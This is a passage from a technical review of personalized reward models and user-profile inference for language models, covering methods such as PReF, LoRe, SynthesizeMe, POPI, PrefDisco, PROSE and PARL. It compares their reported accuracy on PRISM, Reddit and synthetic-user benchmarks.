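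These methods also differ in how many features they can use. Meta Reward Modeling improved slightly when it went from one feature to two, and hardly at all beyond that. PReF's gains shrank after six features, in a test with 40 answers from each user and preferences that mostly came from language models.

### Choosing the next question

PReF gives each candidate pair of answers an uncertainty score and asks about the pair that scores highest. If d is the difference between the two answers' feature scores, the uncertainty is proportional to

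√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ σ′(w · d_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made. H measures how much information they give about each direction in which the weights could vary. β is the strength of the penalty on large weights and is unrelated to the β that constrains a policy. Comparisons with uncertain outcomes count for more because σ′, the slope of the σ curve, is larger for them.

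With β = 0.1, another pair like Ruth's first three scores 2.3, while a pair with one brief answer and one that gives sources scores 4.5. PReF would therefore choose the second kind of pair for Ruth to compare next. It can create this pair by steering a language model to write two answers that differ in the required direction.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. Ruth would answer about 25 fewer questions, but the ones she answered would be designed to be hard for her.

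### Accuracy with few comparisons

Bose and colleagues reported that on PRISM, with about four comparisons from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0 per cent of those users' other choices, ten percentage points more than pooled training. *One Adapts to Any* then reran LoRe and competing methods on the same two datasets of real people's choices. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

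| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* | Reddit TLDR, Bose and colleagues | Reddit TLDR, *One Adapts to Any* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
| GPO | not tested | 64.2 | not tested | 68.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9 | not tested | 69.0 |

The Reddit figures allow 50 comparisons for each new user and 100 for each user in the training data.

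In the second set of results, LoRe scores a point below pooled training on PRISM. Even before further training, the existing reward model that both teams started from predicted 57.3 per cent of the Reddit choices in one paper and 62.6 per cent in the other, so the teams must have prepared the data or run the model differently. *One Adapts to Any* promotes its own method, but that method also has only a modest advantage over pooled training, 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. With embeddings from a newer reward model, it reached 65.2 and 69.6 per cent. Until someone explains the discrepancy between the papers, it is safer to assume that four comparisons add very little to pooled training and fifty add about a point.

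Accuracy rises much faster when the users are simulated. With nine comparisons from each user, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of the choices of one set of simulated users, compared with 86.4 per cent for pooled training. But each of those users was defined as a weighted sum of ten reward models, so they were built to fit LoRe's formula.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on users simulated by language models, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise responses. PReF scored 77 per cent after 5 answers from the user, 83 after 10 and 85 after 20. VPL scored 78, 80 and 80. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures in the text as a measure of how well the reward ranks pairs, but call them win rates in a caption.

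Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the remaining 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it personalized with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77.

This result is encouraging because the features came entirely from role-played users. However, the volunteers chose only between a standard answer and one fitted to them, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like. Including a third answer, fitted to someone else, would have shown how much.

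These methods also serve some users badly, which average accuracy doesn't show. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9 per cent of choices for the worst-predicted tenth of new users, which is worse than guessing. Without the learned starting point, the figure was 36.1 per cent. Part of this is chance, because some users will always score low when each has few test comparisons. Still, training an assistant on such a reward would steer it away from what those users chose.

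### Personalized RewardBench

Many PRISM pairs contain one answer that almost anyone would prefer. Ma and colleagues designed Personalized RewardBench to avoid such pairs. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with a list of what its asker wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, with instructions to meet the asker's criteria in one and avoid them in the other.

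Five annotators divided up the answers and rated them from 1 to 5. The answers that met the criteria averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for personal fit in each of three subject areas, and the others averaged about 1.5. When annotators found fault with an answer, Ma and colleagues had it rewritten using the annotators' comments. These rewrites affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

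The annotators checked answers against a list of criteria. The people who had asked the questions never saw the answers, so the "correct" choice is the one that meets the criteria, and the asker might have picked the other.

The rejected answers also scored lower on every general measure, by as much as 0.67 points for helpfulness in the society and culture questions, so the pairs are less evenly matched than Ma and colleagues suggest when they describe the general quality as equivalent. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the answer that met the criteria.

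| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| VPL, given the user's history | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| GPO, given the user's history | 60.6 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Pooled training, given the user's history | 60.7 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
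| Classifier that sees only function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |

Except in the cases noted in the table, the models had no information about the user. They still did much better than chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. In one pair, the asker wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, and a model could choose the answer that included this advice just because it was good workplace advice.

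The two kinds of answer differ in style, which is another possible explanation. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer more than 61 per cent of the time (last row). When Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than about two points. That suggests the reward models were not relying on exact wording, though a paraphrase can preserve other features of style, such as how an answer is organized.

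The most useful result is that Gemini 3 Flash scored more than 20 points higher with the criteria than without them. The model could apply Ruth's standards almost perfectly when it had them in writing, so its lower score without them came from not knowing the standards.

The benchmark cannot measure how well VPL or GPO learns from comparisons, because each user appears with only one question. Ma and colleagues had to adapt both methods to read text about the user, and trained them on Chatbot Arena data. The rankings also changed with the underlying language model. On a smaller Llama model, pooled training without any user history scored between 69 and 71 per cent, higher than both VPL and GPO.

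Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better assistants. They used each of six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small model by reinforcement learning, and a language-model judge graded the results against each asker's criteria. The reward model with the highest benchmark score did best in both tests, but the one with the lowest came second in both. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the judge's grades was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For a benchmark based on PRISM, the correlations were lower, at 0.09 and 0.14. Six models are too few to establish how well either benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting assistant.

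### Giving users someone else's parameters

If a reward model has learned something about Ruth, it should work less well for her with another person's weights. In September 2026, Ma, Zhang and Zhao, who also worked on Personalized RewardBench, reported a test of this kind in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They used XRec, a dataset in which the task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular user. Each reference explanation is based on the user's own review.

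A Qwen model with a summary of the user in its prompt wrote 64 candidate explanations, and each method picked one. The researchers scored each pick by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the series' share of each text into a score from 0 to 1. For example, "short answers with clear sources" and "short answers and good sources" share three of their five words, so they score 0.6.

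Ma, Zhang and Zhao fitted LoRe and PReF to up to eight of each user's earlier interactions, and gave VPL and GPO the same data as input. They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with those of a different user. For every trained method, this changed the ROUGE-L score of the resulting selection by at most 0.0008.

On the Amazon part of XRec, choosing explanations with the researchers' own ranker, a small network that reads the user summary and needs no comparisons, gained about 0.07 over taking a single candidate. The other trained methods came close to it, and GPO did slightly better. But almost none of their benefit depended on having the right user's data. They had learned which explanations tend to resemble what reviewers write, which worked about as well for one reviewer as for another.

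The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model having already personalized the candidates. All 64 came from a prompt that described the user, so the methods only had to pick the best one. If an assistant wrote without a description of Ruth, more of the personalization would depend on her weights, and the test does not cover that case. The researchers also generated the comparisons automatically, treating whichever candidate had the higher ROUGE-L score as the user's choice. Such data might barely reflect a preference for sources over brevity, and ROUGE-L could also miss that preference in the results.

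Swapping in another annotator's examples can have a larger effect when people make the choices themselves, as He and colleagues found with their prompted judges. Doing the same swap for LoRe or Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM would show how much of their accuracy depends on the individual, and would require no new data.

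## Inferring the user's profile from chats and memory

Most people never make the comparisons that per-user reward models need, but they do leave chats, which an assistant with a memory feature already turns into notes about them. A developer can give these notes to a persona-conditioned judge as the user's profile.

ChatGPT usually takes these notes without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of 2,050 memories without a request from the user. The memories came from people who had donated their chat logs. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) puts the share at 95 per cent of 7,051 memory updates.

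A profile affects an answer or a verdict through three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the user's past chats and lists attributes, meaning lasting facts or preferences such as "is a Java developer" or "prefers bullet points".
2. **Relevance.** When a new prompt arrives, a model picks the attributes that should affect the answer.
3. **Use.** The assistant writes an answer with those attributes in its prompt, or a judge consults them to choose between two answers.

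In the most thorough test of the pipeline so far, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check each step separately, using 550 real conversations.

### Extracting attributes

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The researchers treated all chats from one internet address as one user, so a household could count as a single person. Llama 3.3 70B read the chats and listed user attributes, with a reason and a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged it to guess and told it to be exhaustive. They then dropped attributes with a confidence below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates.

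Three annotators checked 1,983 user attributes against the chats they were extracted from, and accepted, doubted or rejected each one. Some attributes came from real chats and others from synthetic chats in three existing benchmarks. The annotators doubted or rejected attributes from real chats more often, by 22 percentage points, so tests on synthetic chats make extraction look easier than it is on real ones.

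The annotators flagged 1,225 attributes in total, and GPT-5.4 sorted them by the likely reason for the flag. Of these, 53.9 per cent were overgeneralizations, such as "is learning French" from one translation request. In 20.3 per cent, the excerpt did not contain the evidence. In another 16.1 per cent, the model confused the task with the user, as when it concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

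The annotators often disagreed about what counts as enough evidence. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

ChatGPT's own memories look more reliable. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's history, and it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One weak case was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after the user asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana". Even a faithful paraphrase can make a poor attribute, since a memory such as "Preparing for a job interview" may be true this week but misleading in a year.

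Users themselves report similar accuracy. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a tool had drawn from their own chats. The users rated 77.2 per cent as accurate and were comfortable with most of them. The errors were the same kinds that Zhang and colleagues found. The tool had treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and a one-off request as a habit. Participants picked about half of the inferences and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive, so the sample was not random.

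Models make up more about a user when they have less information about them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and six writing tasks. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of claims about the user went beyond the evidence. The rate was 27 per cent for the most concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, and 59 per cent for imaginative ones, such as describing the user's apartment. The higher figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a model asked to describe an unseen apartment has to invent details.

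A wrong inference can also stay in the profile. In a pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of chat. Nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred attributes at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5 per cent of earlier ones, though the prompt did tell the models to preserve what they had.

#### A trained verifier

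Zhang and colleagues tried to catch problematic attributes before they were used. They gave GPT-5.4 the annotators' instructions, and it caught 48 per cent of them. With a prompt that described the common errors, it caught 97 per cent, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, did better after training on the annotators' verdicts. It caught 93 per cent of the problematic attributes, and 59 per cent of its flags were correct.

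False alarms matter less than misses here, because a flag only sends the attribute back to the extractor for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, one round of revision raised the acceptance rate from 58 to above 90 per cent. However, an extractor can also get an attribute accepted by making it vaguer, and one like "once asked about French" is of little use to a judge.

### Choosing what is relevant

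For the relevance step, Zhang and colleagues paired the WildChat users' attributes with 41 new prompts from another dataset. The same three annotators and five language models judged, for almost 4,000 pairs, whether the attribute should affect the answer.

The human annotators marked about 20 per cent of attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. The models agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was lower (0.30). A developer who checks one model's choices against another's would therefore find them agreeing on attributes that people consider irrelevant.

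One prompt asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labeled "the user is a creative individual" as relevant because the answer could mention composing. The instructions partly encouraged this, since they called for a yes if the attribute would change the response in *any* way, and the models may have applied that more literally than the annotators did. But the annotators could see the models' votes, which could have led them to agree with the models more often and made the gap between them look smaller.

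Asking a model for the relevant attributes worked better than searching for ones that resemble the prompt, since a fact about the user can be relevant even if it shares no words or topic with the question. Training on the annotators' majority vote helped most. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and RoBERTa as a simple classifier. The table gives percentages.

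| Model | Share of its selections that people also selected | Share of people's selections that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa after training | 60.8 | 60.5 |

After training, Qwen3-4B reasoned that creativity should not change the answer to a factual question. It also missed a third of the attributes that people wanted used. RoBERTa's test set covered only five prompts, so its figures in particular could change with other questions.

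Other studies found the same overuse in assistants with memory. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for irrelevant, repetitive and sycophantic uses of memory, systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant to the question, and the models then gave them too much weight. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues had a model reason about what the user meant before it applied any stored preference. This fixed 80 per cent of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant.

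### Writing and judging with the profile

Zhang and colleagues tested the last step on its own by using only attributes that most annotators had called relevant. Five models each wrote a generic answer and a personalized one, and the annotators rated their preference between the two in light of each attribute, from 1 (strongly preferred the generic answer) to 5 (strongly preferred the personalized one).

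People rated 54.6 per cent of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The personalized answers' average rating was 3.18, barely above neutral, even though people, not models, had chosen which attributes to use. Language-model judges rated the same answers higher, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02.

Correlations between the judges' ratings and the human average ran from 0.11 to 0.38. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. These correlations are low, but the annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another, which limits how well any judge could do.

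Several open models used as judges scored an answer higher just for containing a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning". People were indifferent to such phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down. The models that wrote these phrases most often also tended to reward them most, though a pattern across five models is only suggestive. If such a judge supplies the training verdicts, the assistant will learn to mention Ruth's bookkeeping whether or not it helps her.

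#### When the raters are the users

The annotators read a stranger's attributes and imagined what that person would want, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge in a blog post, the Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, that averaging people into one standard removes the variation that personalization is supposed to serve. For example, a user might welcome a reference to her hobby that three annotators found pointless.

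*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and judged answers to their own past questions. For each question, a model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without any. When the model had the ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 per cent of cases and the one without in 41.9 per cent, and called the rest about the same. They preferred the answer with memory in 43.3 per cent of cases when the instruction was to use memory only when it would clearly help, and in 34.6 per cent when it was to use memory wherever possible.

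So the users were no more likely to prefer personalized answers than the strangers had been. But the result depended on which model wrote the answers. Participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers had picked the questions on which memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe an average chat.

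Here too, automatic judges chose answers with memory more often than participants did. Participants chose the answer with memory in 45 per cent of the 291 pairs on which they had a strong preference. GPT-5.2, given the same memories, chose it in 67 per cent, and Skywork, an existing reward model, in 81 per cent. GPT-5.2 matched the participants' choices in 58.1 per cent of cases, compared with 55.0 per cent for a rule that always picked the answer without memory.

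A weighted sum of 12 features, with the same weights for everyone, scored 72.8 per cent on people it had not been fitted to. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they kept 73.9 per cent of their strong preferences, so there was little room for improvement. But much of what the model learned was how people like answers to look, since its two largest weights were for extra headings and extra length, and the features unrelated to memory scored 67.0 per cent alone.

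*UXBench Pro* (2026) also tests how much a judge's verdict depends on having the right profile. The judge preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5 per cent of comparisons without a profile and in 54.8 per cent with the user's true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one undid 57 per cent of that drop, so the judge was using the match between profile and user. The other 43 per cent of the drop came from having any profile to read.

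### Keeping the profile that predicts best

An extractor that only lists a user's attributes can't determine which ones help predict the user's choices. Two methods write a profile and then test it against those choices. Both need some comparisons judged by the user, so neither can work from chats alone.

#### SynthesizeMe

SynthesizeMe is the method behind the personas and examples that Ryan and colleagues gave their prompted judges. It works in three steps:

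1. A language model sees some of the user's comparisons without being told the choices. For each one it explains which answer the user might prefer and makes a prediction. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices, which the method has held out.
2. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations.
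3. With the persona in the prompt, the method searches in the same way for the past choices that work best as examples. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The held-out choices test whether the model's explanations of a user's choices also predict choices it hasn't seen. If it attributes Ruth's green-tea choice to a preference for brevity, that explanation should fail on a held-out comparison where she picked the longer, sourced answer.

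A bad explanation can pass by luck when a user has made few comparisons, and half of the Chatbot Arena users in the benchmark had made seven or fewer. If three of a user's comparisons are held out, a set of explanations no better than a coin toss has a one-in-eight chance of predicting all three. With ten independent sets like this, the chance that at least one predicts all three is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 per cent.

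Personas hardly helped the judge on PRISM, but examples did. The table shows the percentage of Chatbot Arena choices that the judges predicted correctly. The 95 per cent margins of error are about four points for the prompted judges and about five for pooled training.

| What the model had to go on | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Notes from earlier chats, in the style of ChatGPT's memory | 58.1 | 57.6 |
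| SynthesizeMe persona | 59.2 | 53.7 |
| SynthesizeMe examples | 55.1 | 62.0 |
| SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Pooled training, nothing about the user | 68.3 | 71.5 |

The full prompt raised accuracy by five to eight points, but for the larger model, adding the persona to the examples did not improve accuracy. The gain grew by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison a user had, up to the maximum of 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested.

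Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas were accurate. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched that statement. It rated 56.1 per cent of the 70B model's personas as strong matches. When the researchers paired the personas with random participants' statements, it still rated 46 to 47 per cent as strong matches. Most of the matches therefore came from descriptions that would fit many people, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers.

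#### POPI

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model that writes the user's profile, rewarding it for the profile's effect on an assistant. The earlier *RLPF* (2024) rewarded a summarizer when another model could predict the user's next activity from its summary.

The summarizer reads what is known about a user and writes a summary z. A fixed assistant then reads z along with a prompt x for which the user's choice is known. The loss is that of DPO, with the summary added to the prompt:

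ℓ = −log σ( β log [π(chosen | x, z) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x, z) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

At this stage π_ref is the same assistant without the summary. If z changes neither answer's probability, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If z doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, the loss with β = 1 falls to −log σ(log 4) = 0.22. The summarizer writes eight summaries for each user, and GRPO makes those with the lowest loss more likely. An optional second stage trains the assistant on the finished summaries.

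The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the personalized answer to one the assistant wrote without information about the user. ELIX covers explanations at five educational levels, Review covers media reviews, and Roleplay covers conversation with detailed characters. Tokens are the word pieces that a language model processes.

| What the assistant had to go on | Tokens (ELIX) | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
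|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's past choices in full | 3,175 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 536 | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| POPI summary | 53 | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| POPI summary, assistant also trained | 53 | 64.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |

Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain on ELIX, because untrained summaries cut to 79 tokens won only 47.5 per cent of the time. The trained summaries also worked in eight assistants that had played no part in the training, with average win rates of 70.8 per cent on ELIX and 79.9 on Review, but only 52.6 on Roleplay.

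All these users were invented, and GPT-4o judged the answers by reading their personas. ELIX has only five kinds of reader, and a summary that mentions "child-centric language and simple definitions" identifies one of them. Real people's tastes are harder to categorize. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, Chen and colleagues measured how often the summary moved the assistant toward the answer marked as preferred, with 50 per cent as the baseline. Summaries of demographic details scored 60.4 per cent. Summaries of the user's own posts, the nearest thing to a chat history, scored 50.9 per cent, a difference from the baseline within the margin of error. Training the assistant as well raised the score for posts to 54.5 per cent.

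### From one false attribute to a wrong verdict

Both methods select profiles by how well they predict, which doesn't guarantee that the profiles are true. For example, Ruth once asked an assistant to explain blood pressure in words a nine-year-old could follow, because she was helping a neighbour's son with his homework. The extractor turns this into "prefers simple explanations without technical detail" and gives it a confidence of 0.8, which is above the 0.4 cutoff, so the attribute is kept.

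Months later, the developer is training Ruth's assistant, and one prompt is about whether it is safe to take magnesium with blood pressure tablets. The relevance model selects Ruth's supposed dislike of technical detail, as any careful person would, because a real dislike *should* affect this answer. A better relevance filter cannot correct this error, because the attribute is relevant to the prompt even though it is false.

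The judge then compares two answers. Answer A is a plain, three-sentence reply that it is usually fine. Answer B is longer, with a list of the types of tablet that can interact with magnesium and a link to a review. The judge's rubric gave sources 60 per cent of the weight and brevity 40 before the false attribute was added. The weights are now 40 per cent for simplicity, 36 for sources and 24 for brevity.

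| | Sources | Brevity | Simplicity | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Answer B | 9 | 5 | 3 | 7.4 | 5.6 |

B would have won easily, and Ruth would have picked it, but the judge picks A on the grounds that she likes things kept simple. The developer's code records A as chosen and B as rejected, and DPO on that pair makes the assistant slightly more likely to give unsourced answers. The judge's prompt includes the same attribute for every other health question, so the error repeats.

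A verifier like Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa would have had a good chance of stopping this at the start, since one request is weak evidence of a lasting preference. SynthesizeMe's check would have caught it only if Ruth's held-out choices included one between a simple answer and an answer with sources.

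## Preferences the user writes down and preferences the model infers

Ruth never saw the note that she prefers simple explanations, so she had no chance to delete it. She could instead write what she wants in custom instructions, a setting for standing directions to the assistant, and the developer could build the judge's rubric from those. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify themselves, from implicit ones, which a model infers from behavior.

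### Turning one sentence into scored criteria

Suppose Ruth writes, "Keep answers short and give me your sources." Before a judge can score answers consistently against that sentence, someone (usually another language model) has to turn it into criteria with levels. A first attempt might look like this, with half the weight on each criterion:

| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
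| Short | Over 300 words | 100 to 300 words | Under 100 words |
| Sources | None | Names a source without a link | Links to a source |

Ruth then asks how to claim back overpaid tax. Answer A has 60 words and links to a blog, while answer B has 180 words and links to the tax office's instructions. A wins with an average of 5, because it scores 5 on both criteria, while B scores 3 and 5, for an average of 4.

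But by "short" Ruth may have meant no longer than the question requires, and by "sources" she may have meant ones she can trust. Under a rubric based on that reading, A could score 5 for length and 3 for its source, an average of 4, while B could score 5 for both and now win. Both rubrics are reasonable readings of her sentence and use the same weights, which she didn't specify either.

She also didn't say when the instruction applies. If the sources criterion covers every prompt, any normal wedding toast scores 1 on it, and a policy in training can gain points by adding a footnote. Assistants already make a similar mistake with stored preferences. Feng and colleagues gave a model a note saying that the user enjoys a lively home full of people, then asked it a shopping question about a moody cat. The note sharply raised the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively" from close to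 zero.

### PrefDisco: levels around a stated value

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, automated the step from preference to rubric. They used language models to generate 100 personas and list each persona's preferences for a particular problem, giving each preference a value and an importance. A language model then wrote one criterion per preference, describing what would earn a score of 1, 3 or 5.

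The levels are centered on the stated value. In the example in Li and colleagues' prompt, a user rates their comfort with linear algebra at 3 (intermediate). An answer pitched at that level scores 5, and one that is occasionally too advanced or too basic scores 3. An answer far off in either direction, such as graduate-level theory or basic arithmetic, scores 1. If Ruth's "short" were scored this way, a five-word answer could score as badly as a five-page one.

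The total is a weighted average of the scores. One persona, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, had 23 preferences for a problem about percentages. A generic answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 2.82 out of 5. It got 5 for its step-by-step structure, but 1 each for lacking diagrams and gardening analogies. With 23 criteria, even the most important had only about 5 per cent of the weight, so getting a 1 instead of a 5 on it lowered the total by about 0.2 points.

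Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten sets of questions under three conditions: with no information about the persona, with up to five turns to ask about preferences, and with the full list of preferences. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0 per cent), the answers fitted the persona worse after the model asked questions than when it had no information. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and asking more questions correlated with a better fit (0.445).

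Giving models an accurate statement of the user's preferences can also make their answers less accurate. Models answered 65.2 per cent of the problems correctly with no information about the preferences, 61.8 per cent with the full list and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask about them.

Language models wrote the personas, values and rubrics, and another model, GPT-4.1, did the scoring. The study shows how to turn a stated value into levels, but no real user checked whether the levels matched what they meant.

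### Whether people stand by what they wrote

Real people wrote the PRISM constitutions in 2023. Each was two to five sentences long, and participants were invited in the instructions to describe what should change between contexts, such as professional help and storytelling.

Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their old text, and 92.0 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Even so, 46.8 per cent edited it when given the chance. The edits added, deleted or replaced 121 characters on average, roughly the length of a sentence. Some added exceptions to an absolute rule and others made a rule depend on the topic or task, details that Ruth's sentence lacks.

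So a developer can probably use a two-year-old statement, especially after letting the user revise it. The 92.0 per cent may be somewhat too high, since agreeing with one's old text is easier than writing the same thing again. The figure also isn't evidence that the statements predict choices. Common themes in the statements include accuracy, politeness and freedom from bias, which most people want, so they do little to help a judge tell one user from another.

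### Inferring preferences from writing samples

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, take the opposite approach. Their method, PROSE, writes a description of the user's preferences from things the user has written:

1. The model attempts a task the user has already done, such as an email, and follows its current description of the user if it has one.
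2. It compares its version with the user's and revises the description to reduce the difference. It then tries again, up to five times.
3. It splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores how well the user's earlier samples support each part. It drops the parts with little support.

In the main test, GPT-4o played the users, writing emails and summaries according to hidden lists of preferences. The method received five samples from each user. A language-model judge rated how well the assistant's writing followed the hidden list, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly exhibits it). The judge also rated how closely the inferred description matched the list, on a five-point scale. The table gives averages over four models.

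| What the assistant had to go on | Fit of its writing | Match of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 | none to match |
| Description from CIPHER, an earlier method | 0.14 | 1.44 |
| Description from PROSE | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| The writing samples themselves | 1.37 | none to match |
| Samples and PROSE description | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| The hidden list itself | 1.83 | 3.87 |

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a 33 per cent improvement over CIPHER, meaning that PROSE covered an extra third of the distance between the first row and the last. Much of this came from better prompts, since the improvement was only 12 per cent over a version of CIPHER that used PROSE's prompts.

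PROSE's descriptions led to much better writing than CIPHER's but were hardly any closer to the true preferences. The models often missed a broad preference, such as writing in the style of a tweet, and instead listed specific features of that style, like emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags. Such a description can work well on familiar tasks and still be a poor account of what the user wants.

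The last row is weaker evidence for asking users what they want than it looks, because GPT-4o wrote every sample from the hidden list, so the list left nothing out. Ruth's custom instructions would be far less complete. In a small check, 16 people preferred texts based on both the samples and the description to texts based on the samples alone 69.4 per cent of the time, but the texts were written for the simulated users, not for the participants.

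### PARL: learning to write the rubric

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the rubric. Its method, PARL, proposes yes-or-no criteria from up to ten of a user's recent texts and keeps only the criteria that hold across those texts. A text's score is the probability that a judge model answers "yes" to a criterion, averaged over all the criteria.

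During training, the rubric writer earns more reward when the user's own text outscores five imitations by language models. The central term in the reward is a product over the imitations:

Γ = σ(20 · (S(user's text) − S(imitation 1))) × … × σ(20 · (S(user's text) − S(imitation 5)))

If the user's text scores 0.9 and every imitation scores 0.8, each factor is σ(2) = 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If all six texts score the same, the product is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. The PARL-A version also multiplies the product by S(user's text), so the user's own writing has to satisfy the criteria.

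The table shows the percentage of texts that met every criterion in the rubric. The first figure is for the user's own text and the second is for the most successful type of imitation.

| Rubric writer | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 93.1 / 93.0 | 89.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 81.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 79.4 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 83.6 | 76.5 / 78.7 |
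| Qwen3-8B trained without imitations | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after PARL-A | 93.1 / 90.5 | 84.8 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 81.4 |

The third row shows that without the imitations, the model learned to write criteria so loose that almost any text passed. PARL-A's rubrics were good at spotting generic writing, since only 22 to 33 per cent of texts by a model with no information about the user met them. But the margin over the best imitations was just 1.8 to 7.8 points, and those imitations came from methods that PARL had trained against.

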